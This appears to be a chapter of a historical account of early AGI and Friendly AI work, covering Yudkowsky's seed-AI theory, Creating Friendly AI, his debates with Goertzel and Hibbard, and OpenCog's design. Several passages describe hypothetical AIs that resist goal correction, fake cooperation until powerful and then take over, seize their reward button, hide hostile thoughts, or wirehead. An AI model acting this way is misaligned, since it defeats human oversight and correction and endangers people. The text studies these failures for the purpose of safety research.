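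Yudkowsky imagined a world where nobody understood how addition works. Volunteers on the internet would collect sums, philosophers would ask how the symbol "thirty-seven" gets its meaning, and optimists would blame the failure of Artificial Addition on slow computers.

He believed that much of the trouble with common sense in AI had the same cause. A program that reasons only from stored statements has to be told that anyone who travels from A to B and from B to C has travelled from A to C, that if X overtakes Y on the way to B, X is now closer to B, and endlessly many more such facts. A program that can picture a route can find them by inspecting the picture. On this view, a program that could simulate cutting a lump of peanut butter would not need Cyc's assertion about the two halves.

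Yudkowsky thought semantic networks, which he called "poisonous to AI research", were even worse than the table of sums. A stranger reading the table could work out from its regularities that it was about addition. But if someone replaced every name in a semantic network with a random one, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". This is McDermott's renaming test, which Yudkowsky cites elsewhere in the paper.

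He admitted that the analogy was partly unfair and that it did not prove AI had failed for this reason. The claim about renaming is also a little too strong, because the pattern of links in a very large network might be distinctive enough for someone to match it to another network that still has its labels. Even then, the program itself could not recognise a hamburger on a plate.

Yudkowsky's other main complaint was that programmers hand-coded knowledge that an AI should learn for itself. Evolution gave people circuits for seeing edges and surfaces, but they have to learn about butterflies. If a programmer supplies a concept ready-made, the AI may be unable to take it apart or revise it. Yudkowsky called this "opacity", meaning opacity to the AI, since the programmer could still read the concept. The concept would also lack the memories and related concepts that the AI would have picked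 up while learning it.

Yudkowsky's design therefore has explicit structure without being classical symbolic AI. People choose the main parts and how they fit together, and the AI learns most of the contents. He thought the most important skill an AI developer could have was knowing what not to program.

### Five levels and a triangular light bulb

The design has five levels, each of which depends on the one below.

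| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from | Role in picturing a triangular light bulb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Functions and data structures | Programmers write it | Runs the levels above |
| Sensory modalities | Systems that detect features, such as edges, and can also produce them | Programmers design them | Provide the space for the picture |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns | The AI learns them from experience | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
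| Thoughts | Combinations of concepts that change a mental picture | The AI invents them when needed | Applies "triangular" to "light bulb" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | The AI produces it by thinking | Might use the picture to design a lamp |

Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges and a bulb on its square base, and he tried to reconstruct how his mind had produced this image.

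The word "triangular" had to contribute its shape without the colour or line thickness of any remembered triangle. A triangle is flat and a bulb is not, so Yudkowsky guessed that his mind tried several concepts related to "triangle" at once and that "pyramid" fitted best. The resulting glass pyramid had sharp edges that could cut someone, so the edges became round. After that the picture was stable.

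All this seemed to take less than a second. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the process could include fewer than 200 sequential steps. Yudkowsky inferred that the system that spots sharp glass in real life must also react to imagined glass, since a long chain of reasoning would be too slow. He used the example to illustrate his theory, not as evidence for it, because people are unreliable observers of their own thinking.

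A sensory modality must work in both directions to make such pictures. When someone looks at a lemon, feature detectors turn patches of light into edges, then surfaces, then an object. When someone imagines a red lemon, feature controllers work from the object down to its details. The lemon has to change colour but keep its texture and curved surface, so the controllers can't just paint every point the same red.

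Yudkowsky advised against copying human vision in an early AI and suggested three simpler modalities: one for billiard balls in a simulated world, one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and one for computer code. A good modality recognises the same thing under different conditions, as human colour vision does. Natural surfaces vary in colour along about five to seven dimensions, but natural light varies along only three. People have three kinds of colour receptor, which is too few to distinguish all surfaces but enough to correct for the lighting, so a red fruit still looks red at sunset. Similarly, a modality for code should recognise two differently written programs for the Fibonacci numbers as the same algorithm.

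Concepts come from experience in these modalities. For example, the AI might play a game in which only some objects open a lock. It notices that the successful ones have similar colours and stores the centre and spread of that cluster as the core of a new concept, "red". It can then compare a new object's colour with the cluster, or load the central colour into an imagined object to make it red. The core of any concept must support both uses, have enough internal structure to combine with other concepts, and be learnable in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky regarded meeting all these requirements at once as the fundamental challenge.

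Yudkowsky's most detailed example of a learned concept is the number five. The AI remembers one group of five objects and pairs them off with the objects in a new group. If neither group has anything left over, the new group also has five. A programmer could write a counter far more easily, but a counter for billiard balls would not count groups of balls, events in another modality or the AI's own thoughts unless the programmer had foreseen each use. The pairing procedure also has parts the AI can alter. If the AI changes it to require leftover objects in the new group, it becomes a test for "more than five". Lenat had likewise made EURISKO's heuristics easier to improve by splitting them into small slots.

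At the level of thoughts, some processes suggest what to think next and others judge whether the suggestion is interesting. Suppose the AI believes that all red billiard balls are gigantic. If it imagines a red one, it should imagine a gigantic ball, and if it sees a small red one, it should notice the conflict and ask why. Unlike a production system that stops when no rule matches, the AI can leave the question open and think about something else.

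These thoughts did not have to be English sentences. Yudkowsky expected that programmers might have to record them and translate them into a form humans could understand. The programmers would know what each part of the AI was for, but would still need a way to interpret what it had learned and was thinking.

### Four degrees of binding

A programmer who names a variable "ball" may believe that it represents a ball when the connection exists only in the programmer's mind. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished four increasingly demanding degrees of binding between a model and reality. An AI with a billiards modality could show all of them:

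- Sensory: a value inside the AI corresponds to the ball's position.
- Predictive: the AI correctly predicts where a moving ball will be.
- Decisive: the AI predicts what each of three available pushes would do, and chooses the one with the best result.
- Manipulative: the AI starts from the result it wants and invents a series of actions, such as first moving another ball out of the way.

A program can pass the third test by trying every available action in its model, if there are only a few. This soon becomes impossible when the action has many parts. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten lowercase letters, so a program that needs a particular kind of string must reason backwards from its goal or find a pattern that narrows the search.

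The tests are useful because someone can apply them without accepting the rest of the theory. The household robot that mistakes a vase for a cup fails the first test, even if its rules look sensible. EURISKO had a strong binding to the Traveller rules but none to real naval warfare.

Yudkowsky applied the same tests to an AI's model of itself. An imaginary AI named Aisa might notice which of its heuristics it uses, predict their results and then decide to give the useful ones more computing time. It could then use its symbol "Aisa" in ways it could not use "hamburger" or "G0025". He thought it could legitimately say "I" once its plans also took into account that its own decisions would determine its future actions. He said he was not claiming that this would make it conscious or give it moral rights.

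### How a weak mind could help build itself

A seed AI would use a self-model of this kind to improve its own design. Evolution produced complicated animals long before general intelligence. Yudkowsky expected an AI project to go the other way, starting with a crude but complete mind and making it more sophisticated. He thought even a very weak AI could help its programmers if it had all the necessary parts and they worked together.

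At first, the AI would be no better than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster without understanding their purpose. Later, it might recognise that a linked list and an array can both implement a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first out. Next, it could invent algorithms that improved a simple measure, such as how quickly it retrieves a useful concept. Finally, it would understand how its code produces its intelligence and could add new mental processes. The programmers would do most of the work during much of this process, and Yudkowsky warned that self-improvement was no shortcut to building the first working mind.

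Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of self-improvement from human progress, in which people have accumulated knowledge at an accelerating rate with brains that have hardly changed. A seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. If it got better at programming, it could return to parts of itself it had already rewritten and improve them again.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why such a mind might overtake people:

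- Humans have no sense for code and must reason about it abstractly. He compared a programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex. An AI with a modality for code might program better than people before it matched them in general.
- A processor of the time could take two billion steps a second, or ten million for each firing of a neuron. The brain compensates with around 100 trillion connections that work in parallel, so the AI's advantage would be greatest on long chains of simple steps.
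- An AI could add hardware. The prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years of human evolution. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would increase that much in 3.9 years.
- It could inspect and change its own concepts and attention, and several AIs could share memories and skills directly.

He also listed humans' advantages. Their brains had been tested over a very long time, and neurons are naturally good at completing patterns and tolerating errors. Ordinary code is much more fragile. Changing one random bit can crash a program, while a similar change to a neural network usually does little harm. This fragility was a problem for an AI that was supposed to rewrite itself, and he proposed designing error tolerance into the higher levels.

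From these differences he argued that AI was unlikely to reach human level and stay there. Humans were simply the first species intelligent enough to ask the question, and it would be a strange coincidence if every route to improvement closed at exactly their level. This is a reasonable argument against treating human intelligence as a natural limit, but it doesn't establish how quickly an AI would pass it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes, where what matters is whether each one knocks over the next. Suppose each improvement leads on average to r others of equal value. One initial improvement then produces a total of

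1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. That is two improvements if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the process continues until something else stops it. The paper contains no estimate of any such quantity, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go.

### What people could have tested, and what they built

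Yudkowsky described the paper as "a descriptive rather than a constructive account". It explains what the parts should do but doesn't specify data structures or algorithms for most of them. The biggest omission is a representation for concepts that meets his own requirements. The colour cluster works for "red", but he acknowledged that it could not detect a correlation between two features. He also didn't explain how the AI would get from "five" to the general concept of number, and he left moral reasoning for separate treatment.

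Several of the ideas were nevertheless specific enough to test in 2002. The theory requires feature controllers, and Yudkowsky suggested that the large bundles of nerve fibres running back from higher visual areas to lower ones might act as these controllers. He noted that neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for those fibres, so experiments could have supported or undermined his suggestion. Psychologists could also study one of the theory's main foundations, the idea that concepts come from perceptual experience and can recreate it, without building an AI. Yudkowsky credited the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou with publishing this idea first.

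Yudkowsky's proposed lesson on "five" would have made a good small experiment. The AI faces a series of gates and has to choose the option with five billiard balls each time. Ten correct choices in a row would show that it had found the rule, since with two options per gate this would happen by luck only once in 1,024 attempts. Yudkowsky foresaw that the AI might instead learn to pick "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand", and a careful test would have to rule that out. Researchers could then have asked the AI to count groups of balls and compared its results with those of a program that had a built-in counter.

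At least part of this had been programmed before. Copycat, by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter, solved analogies such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ace become?" by finding correspondences between letters. It had the one-to-one pairing that Yudkowsky's account of "five" needs, although it did not learn new concepts. Running this test as code would also have exposed a mistake in the 2002 text. Yudkowsky wrote that allowing unpaired items in the new group changes the test to "less than or equal to five", but it changes the test to "five or more".

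The central claim was much harder to test. Yudkowsky insisted that five levels were necessary but not sufficient, and that an AI would need the right modalities, concepts and thoughts. If a project with five levels failed, he could reply that it had built the wrong ones. Success by another method would count against the claim that the levels were necessary, but in 2002 nobody had built a generally intelligent program by any method.

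In July 2001 the institute launched a project, led by Dmitriy Myshkin, to develop a programming language called Flare. Myshkin wrote in *flare announcement* that he hoped it would speed up the GISAI project. The Flare Project listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky, who worked on the specifications and architecture.

Flare was to store programs and their data as XML, a text format in which labelled elements can contain other elements. This would let a programmer or a program attach notes to anything without disturbing what was already there. The Singularity Institute (2001) gave the example of an object representing a man named Bob, which records that he has two hands. A separate module about society could add that Bob's social status is 19. Other modules would not read this note unless they searched for it, and another module could annotate the note itself. An AI might attach notes to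 pieces of its own code in the same way. Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that Flare, "an extensible language easily modifiable by Flare programs," would let the AI examine and tinker with its source (*XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*, 2001).

The Singularity Institute hoped to write the first line of Flare in late August 2001. It already expected that the language would not be ready when work on the AI began, and planned to write a prototype in Python in that case. No usable version of Flare is known to have followed. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's theory of mind, since he wrote in 2002 that good programming tools "help with AI development but do not help with AI".

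Yudkowsky planned to start building the mind itself once the institute had the money, but no working program based on the five levels is known. He later rejected this work. According to the *Seed AI* entry in the encyclopedia of LessWrong, the community that grew out of his writing, no seed AI was known to exist. An earlier version of the entry included the view that it might be much harder for neural networks to improve themselves than for a system designed for self-modification from the start.

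## Creating Friendly AI and the mailing-list debates over goal systems, 2000–2006

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length text on what a self-improving AI should want. It described a goal architecture, the part of a design that represents goals, derives subgoals and governs how goals may change. People would build this architecture deliberately, but the AI would eventually be able to rewrite all of it, so he thought locks and unbreakable prohibitions would be useless.

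Yudkowsky took the idea of a safety margin from bridge-building, where an engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic. He planned for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, runs on faulty hardware and has programmers who have made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He also assumed that the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried, so its safety could not depend on people reading its thoughts, even though people would design the parts of its mind.

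### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the problem into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting particular decisions right, so the missing condition that let the household robot take a cup out of someone's hand was a content error. Acquisition means building an AI that can work out such conditions from examples and explanations. Structure means building an AI that wants to learn them, and therefore welcomes the designer's correction.

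Yudkowsky thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He considered acquisition probably harder, but argued that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning and could learn ethics too if it wanted to. He thought content mattered least because an AI with the other two could recover from mistakes in it. His working assumption was "volition-based Friendliness", which meant that the AI should not cause pain, death or change that people haven't agreed to, and should try to fulfil their requests.

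### Subgoals and their parents

In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained on the Extropians mailing list about Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky had worried that an AI asked to solve Goldbach's conjecture might kill everyone to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this showed that Minsky had made little progress on the problem, because a well-designed AI would not pursue a subgoal in a way that defeated the goal it was meant to serve.

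His solution was a "cleanly causal" goal system, which contains only ultimate goals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal is a belief that one event leads to another, desired event. Friendliness is the only ultimate goal, or supergoal. For example, the AI would work on Goldbach's conjecture because it expects a proof to help people. A plan for finding the proof that killed people would have no value in the first place, so Friendliness wouldn't need to overrule it.

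Yudkowsky worked through an example with an AI that wants to make a loud noise, which is worth 100 to it. It has a camera, a microphone and a monitor. During a thunderstorm it notices that noise often follows a flash of light, and it becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, it expects a noise 95% of the time. Ignoring the chance of real lightning at the same moment, flashing the monitor is worth

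0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76

and costs 1. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Silence had a 5% chance if the hypothesis was true and was certain if it was false, so the probability that flashes cause noise falls to

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Another flash is still worth about 16, so the AI tries again. After a second failure, the probability that flashing the monitor will work is about 1%, the expected value is slightly less than the disutility of flashing, and the AI gives up. It does so because its estimate of success has fallen, without any programmed feeling of frustration.

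Yudkowsky applied the same principle to self-improvement. Programmers might want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself, but he thought it would be a mistake to make this a second supergoal. The programmers want a better AI because it could help more people later, and the AI should want to improve for the same reason. If self-improvement were a goal in its own right, the AI would still value it after learning that improving itself was harming people.

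This works only as well as the supergoal. If the AI has a wrong description of Friendliness, all its subgoals inherit the mistake.

### A goal the AI can be wrong about

Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he objects and tries to revise its goals, it points out that the revision would reduce the number of copies. He then gives it the higher goal of making him satisfied with its goal system, and it offers to rewire his brain so that he is completely satisfied.

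Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers want to remove one. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops them, but only two if it lets them. An AI that judges the change by its present goals will therefore try to prevent it. Later researchers called an AI's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility."

Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its stated goal as an uncertain description of something outside itself. He compared this with two simpler ways to represent a goal. An AI that pursues whatever its concept of Friendliness contains can replace the contents with something easy, a failure called wireheading. An AI that pursues a fixed list of conditions has no reason to cheat in this way, but it will resist its programmers' attempts to change the list. Under external reference semantics, the AI pursues the thing that the list imperfectly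 describes, so it gains nothing by rewriting the list, and a correction gives it useful evidence about its goal.

Yudkowsky illustrated how this could work with probabilities that he admitted he had made up. The table applies them to the cup robot, assuming the robot is 90% sure that taking a cup from someone who is drinking is friendly. The table divides 100,000 equally likely possibilities according to whether the act really is friendly and how the programmer responds.

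| Programmer's response | Act is friendly | Act is unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is friendly | 72,000 | 100 |
| Says it is unfriendly | 9 | 9,000 |
| Says nothing | 17,991 | 900 |
| Total | 90,000 | 10,000 |

The programmer says the act is unfriendly. Only 9,009 possibilities remain, and the act is unfriendly in 9,000 of them:

P(unfriendly | correction) = 9,000 / 9,009 ≈ 99.9%

One sentence from the programmer has raised the robot's estimate from 10% to 99.9%. If the programmer had said nothing, the robot's confidence that the act was friendly would have risen slightly, to 95.2%.

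The correction is so powerful because the robot believes programmers very rarely object to a friendly act, only once in 10,000 cases in the table. If it thought they objected one time in ten, the 9 would become 9,000, and the same correction would leave it at 50%.

At first the AI trusts its programmers because they have told it to. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular, but the AI could check their reliability on other subjects, so he warned programmers not to exaggerate. If one in five of their "99% certain" statements turned out to be wrong, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%. A deliberate lie would be worse, because it would cast doubt on everything they had told the AI, including that it could trust them.

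Uncertainty about Friendliness also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers, even if obedience is not one of its goals. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of satisfying the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being friendly. Uncertainty about the description usually affects every option equally, so it does not change the choice. But an action that stopped the programmers from correcting the AI would also remove a way to find out what is missing from the description.

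This reason disappears once the AI thinks, perhaps wrongly, that its programmers have nothing more to teach it. Yudkowsky also warned against simply attaching adjustable numbers to goals: "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." A program that raises or lowers a goal's weight whenever someone types a message may try to control the messages. He described how the AI should think about the difference but gave no algorithm for making it think that way.

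### The reasons behind the programmers' answers

An AI that treats its programmers as a source of information about Friendliness will eventually ask where that information came from. Yudkowsky proposed "shaper/anchor semantics" as the answer. A shaper is anything that produces or changes a person's goals, such as a belief in moral equality or a dislike of arbitrary exceptions. Suppose someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames end in P should count half as much. An AI that had only memorised its programmers' verdicts might not have one for this case, but an AI that had learned why people object to arbitrary distinctions could predict that they would reject the proposal.

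Knowing the reasons would also let the AI correct its programmers. Elsewhere in the text, Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political factions argue bitterly about which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer there tells the AI that cars must keep left. The AI could trace this instruction to a wish to save lives and a belief that driving on the left is safer. If accident records showed the belief was false, the AI could keep the wish and direct cars to the right.

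Anchors deal with reasons that the programmer can't fully explain. If a programmer says that something seems wrong but isn't sure why, the AI records that there is probably an unknown reason and looks for it. It still gives the objection some weight even if the programmer's stated argument turns out to be bad.

"Causal validity semantics" extends this approach to the whole program. The AI sees itself as the result of a causal chain that runs from the programmers' intentions through their design and keystrokes to its code. Yudkowsky compared errors in this chain to typos. Someone who types "frq" while writing "friendly" will normally delete the q because they didn't mean to type it. The AI should likewise repair a flipped bit, a bug or a badly designed goal system. If the programmers decided that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, the AI should help replace it.

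The underlying rule is that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. Tracing the causes all the way back leads from the programmers to evolution and then to lifeless chemicals, which have no moral authority to pass on. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and replied that a rule that abolished all values would also abolish any reason to follow it, but he admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

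In his story about the programmer, an AI with causal validity semantics agrees to change its goals but has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation. A better version has practised on earlier mistakes and knows that a ten-second delay does very little harm, so it asks the programmer whether he meant copies, and he says no.

The story shows what Yudkowsky wanted, but shapers and causal validity describe good behaviour without giving a method for producing it. An AI would need to understand human intentions very well before it could use either idea. Yudkowsky conceded that what the AI had learned about shapers might still be useless when rapid self-improvement first became possible, which is when it would need them most. His goal diagrams also look more precise than the design was. He told readers that a single box might stand for a whole complex of memories and experiences, but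 he didn't explain how to do probability calculations with such a complex.

### AIXI on the AGI list

Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but he did not think he needed a comparable theory before continuing with Novamente, his own AGI project. When he and Yudkowsky argued about this on the AGI list in 2003, Goertzel said it wasn't clear that a systematic theory of AI morality was necessary, or even possible given what people knew then. He expected to find out by experimenting with AGI systems.

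Yudkowsky replied that without a theory Goertzel couldn't know whether the experiments would warn him in time. He described a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that AIs improve slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. While the AI depends on the programmer, cooperation serves its interests, so it appears to learn good behaviour. Once it is much more intelligent, it hides this and offers to design a profitable antibiotic if it can experiment with protein synthesis. A year later it has turned the solar system into computing hardware. Until then, everything the programmer observed had matched his theory.

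Yudkowsky wanted to test such intuitions on a system that nobody could defend by promising to add features later, so he chose AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent set out by Hutter (2007) in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* notes that running it would take more computing power than all the matter in the universe could provide. A limited version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length, but it is still impractical because it has to try all of them, according to a message in the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*.

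Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to imagine using his own approach to moral training on AIXI. If Yudkowsky could show that this would kill everyone and that Goertzel had not noticed, he asked, would Goertzel accept that he was not yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than people? Yudkowsky said Goertzel could carry on with Novamente in the meantime.

Such training could fail. Suppose trainers reward an agent like AIXI by pressing a button. While they control the button, the agent gets the most reward by doing what they like, so they see only good behaviour. If the agent becomes able to take the button and keep people away from it, it can get more reward that way.

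Yudkowsky also claimed that AIXItl would fail at some tasks that people could solve, even when success meant only collecting reward. Shane Legg guessed that he had Gödel's theorem in mind, but Yudkowsky said AIXItl could learn to judge such mathematical statements as well as people do. His example was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma played by an agent and its exact copy. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A person might cooperate, reasoning that the copy will make the same choice and that each will therefore get either 3 points or 1. AIXI's mathematics separates the agent from its environment, so the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. It then expects to gain by defecting whatever the copy does, and both end up with 1 point.

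Goertzel answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. He said that what he noticed about it in a few spare moments revealed little about what his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better. This is a fair objection to using AIXI as a test, but it doesn't remove the risk that an AI will behave well only while its trainers can reward and punish it, because that could happen in many designs.

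Yudkowsky had a weaker case for his broader claim that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident. He agreed that his published work did not show this and said the argument came from a large body of unpublished theory, which Goertzel had no way to check.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a simpler way to make AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would receive positive reinforcement for human happiness and negative reinforcement for human unhappiness. He thought this would work better than rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he considered hopelessly ambiguous.

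Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI could find unwelcome ways to satisfy such a reward. Hibbard replied on SL4 in December 2002 that Yudkowsky was imagining a poor implementation. He argued that a good learner would use a model of the world to connect its actions with their long-term results, a problem known as temporal credit assignment. He thought such a learner would aim for lasting human happiness.

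Hibbard was just as critical of Yudkowsky's proposal. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) pointed out that the guidelines did not rigorously define terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". Yudkowsky's full definition of Friendliness also required the AI to separate what all humans share from their individual personalities. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do this, so someone else would have to choose the AI's values until it became superintelligent. He expected these people to work for companies and governments with five-billion-dollar computers, which would choose profit or power unless the public used regulation to stop them. Yudkowsky had expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable. Hibbard's forecast about who would own the computers has held up well, and his complaint about the definitions was justified.

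The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of failure. He asked whether the AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared this to a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a US Army neural network. The network was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without.

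In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the example contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI could tell human smiles from smileys but might still put them in the same category. Suppose its training examples are three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". Later it sees eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. It could mark only the human smiles "plus", or the smileys as well, and both rules fit all fifteen training examples. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to label the new things without contradicting any of those examples. A more intelligent AI would not thereby know which labels the programmers want, because the labels it chooses depend on how it generalises from its examples.

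Yudkowsky added that the programmers might not get a chance to correct the mistake. A young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody shows it that they don't count. By the time it can, trillions of tiny smiling faces would far outweigh people's frowns.

Hibbard had already changed his proposal in 2004. In the new version, one set of processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as the reward. Another would learn how to make people happy. Yudkowsky thought this had the same problem, because the AI might count tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement.

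In his last reply, Hibbard said that reinforcement learning is a general framework and that Yudkowsky had shown a problem only with particular algorithms. He argued that people constantly rely on each other to classify things in similar ways, and that almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. He thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn this too if its reward depended on agreeing with people. He made a similar point years later in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, saying that human values are part of the world, so an agent with an accurate model of the world will have a model of those values.

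Hibbard was right that a capable AI could learn what people mean by happiness, but it would not necessarily pursue happiness in that sense. An AI can know why its trainers reward it and still prefer to control the reward. Hibbard's 2004 design made human agreement the reward, so it needed some way to make the AI care about real agreement and not just the signals that normally go with it. Yudkowsky had identified this difficulty, but his example did not show that every form of reinforcement learning would fail.

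### What depended on a hand-designed mind

By then, Yudkowsky told Hibbard, he no longer supported the ideas he had proposed in *Creating Friendly AI*. He could not think of any positive proposal in it that was correct, except perhaps a section on the value of information that repeated a standard result. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

The proposals that depend most on a designed mind are cleanly causal goals and causal validity. To make every subgoal a belief about Friendliness, a programmer needs to know where the system stores its goals and beliefs. The network that learned to fetch cups has no obvious place for either. Causal validity assumes that someone intended the AI's code to do something, so that the AI can compare the result with the intention. This is much harder to apply to a weight set by a training algorithm than to a line of code a programmer typed,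 because nobody intended the weight to have any particular value.

External reference semantics needs less, because any agent that is uncertain about what people want, and treats their answers as evidence, has a reason to ask them. Designers could write this uncertainty into a goal system or try to produce it through training. If they use training, they also have to find out whether the AI treats corrections as evidence or has only learned to behave as if it does.

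The problems Yudkowsky described can arise without a hand-designed mind. Any system that judges a change to its goals by its present goals has a reason to resist that change, however it was built. The smiley argument is about learning from examples, so it applies even more directly to trained networks than to his own design.

One practical suggestion in *Creating Friendly AI* could also apply to either kind of system. Yudkowsky considered a "flight recorder" that would let investigators reconstruct everything the AI had thought, but checking the whole record would take as much computing power as the AI had used since it began. He proposed a version that needed less computing power, which would save a human-readable summary of the AI's thoughts to a record the AI could not alter. This would catch an AI that planned to hide something only if the plan appeared in the summary, a person could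 recognise it, and the system recorded it before the AI could carry it out.

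## OpenCog, NARS and other AGI projects, from the 1990s to 2026

While Yudkowsky was working on goal systems, other people on the same mailing lists were writing software they hoped would become generally intelligent. Goertzel built several methods of reasoning and learning around one shared memory. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who worked with him for a time, thought a single method of reasoning might be enough. The entrepreneur Peter Voss wanted to start with perception, and Stan Franklin, a mathematician turned computer scientist, started with a theory of consciousness.

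### From Webmind to OpenCog

In a 2023 talk quoted at length in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), Goertzel recalled that rule-based AI had put him off as a teenager because typing in all the knowledge a human-like mind needs seemed absurd. Once he began programming, he understood why researchers did it anyway: it was extremely hard to get a self-organising system to achieve anything.

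In a 1991 book he defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He thought of a mind as a collection of patterns that recognise patterns in themselves and in the world. His first attempts to program such a system produced nothing practical, and he wondered whether they were too small.

In the late 1990s his company Webmind tried to reach a larger scale by running pattern-recognising agents across the internet. Each agent had its own function, and together they were supposed to produce thought. The computers and networks of the time were not powerful enough, and the company ran out of money in 2001.

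Goertzel reversed this arrangement in his next system, Novamente, which kept all its knowledge in one graph, the Atomspace, and had a small number of processes take turns working on it. He thought this design suited ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor apart, while Webmind would have suited a machine with many thousands of independent processors. Wang and others led the Novamente team with him. In 2008 the team released much of the code as OpenCog, and outside programmers began adding to it.

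### One memory and several methods

Goertzel's team calls both the nodes and the links of the Atomspace "atoms". A link can join any number of atoms, including other links. To record that Anna thinks the cup is in the kitchen, the system links the cup to the kitchen and then links Anna to that link. Atoms also carry numbers, such as a statement's probability and its current importance.

This looks like the semantic networks that Yudkowsky called poisonous, but Goertzel didn't expect a graph of names to think by itself. In his main design for OpenCog, first called CogPrime and later PrimeAGI, several programs read and change the graph:

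- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) derives new statements from old ones and gives each a probability and a measure of confidence.
- MOSES evolves small programs. It scores a population of them on a task, keeps the best and varies them. It also rewrites each program in a standard form, so that a small change to the text is more likely to make a small change in what the program does. Lenat had concluded that AM worked only as long as its definitions had a property like this.
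- Attention allocation treats importance as money. Atoms pay rent to stay in memory, earn wages when a process finds them useful, and pass some of their money to the atoms they link to.
- A pattern miner searches the graph for arrangements of atoms that occur unusually often.

Suppose the household robot runs on OpenCog and somebody asks it for a mug. It has fetched many plastic cups, but never a mug.

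1. Attention allocation gives the new goal a large sum of importance. Some of it flows along links to "mug", "kitchen" and "gripper", so the other processes will probably work on those atoms next. What the robot knows about laundry stays in the background.
2. MOSES looks for a way to pick the mug up. It starts with the program for cups, which squeezes the sides, and tries variations in a simulation. The mug is too wide for the gripper. Every variation scores zero, so MOSES has no better programs to select.
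3. PLN turns to the robot's general knowledge. Suppose 90% of mugs have handles and the gripper can lift 80% of objects with handles. In the house as a whole, 30% of objects have handles and the gripper can lift 50% of objects. It can therefore lift (0.50 − 0.30 × 0.80) / 0.70, or about 37%, of the objects without handles. If mugs resemble other objects in this respect, the probability that it can lift a mug is (0.90 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.37) ≈ 0.76. Nearly all of this comes from mugs with handles.
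4. PLN writes its conclusion into the Atomspace. MOSES starts a new population with programs that grip a handle. Some of them lift the simulated mug a little before it slips, so MOSES now has differences in score to work with and can improve the grip.
5. The robot brings the mug. The success raises PLN's confidence about handles, and attention allocation pays the atoms that contributed.

Goertzel calls this kind of mutual help "cognitive synergy". *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also explains it with a case in which MOSES gets stuck and uses PLN. PLN is supposed to get help in turn. When it has too many possible inferences to try, for example, the pattern miner or attention allocation might identify the ones worth pursuing.

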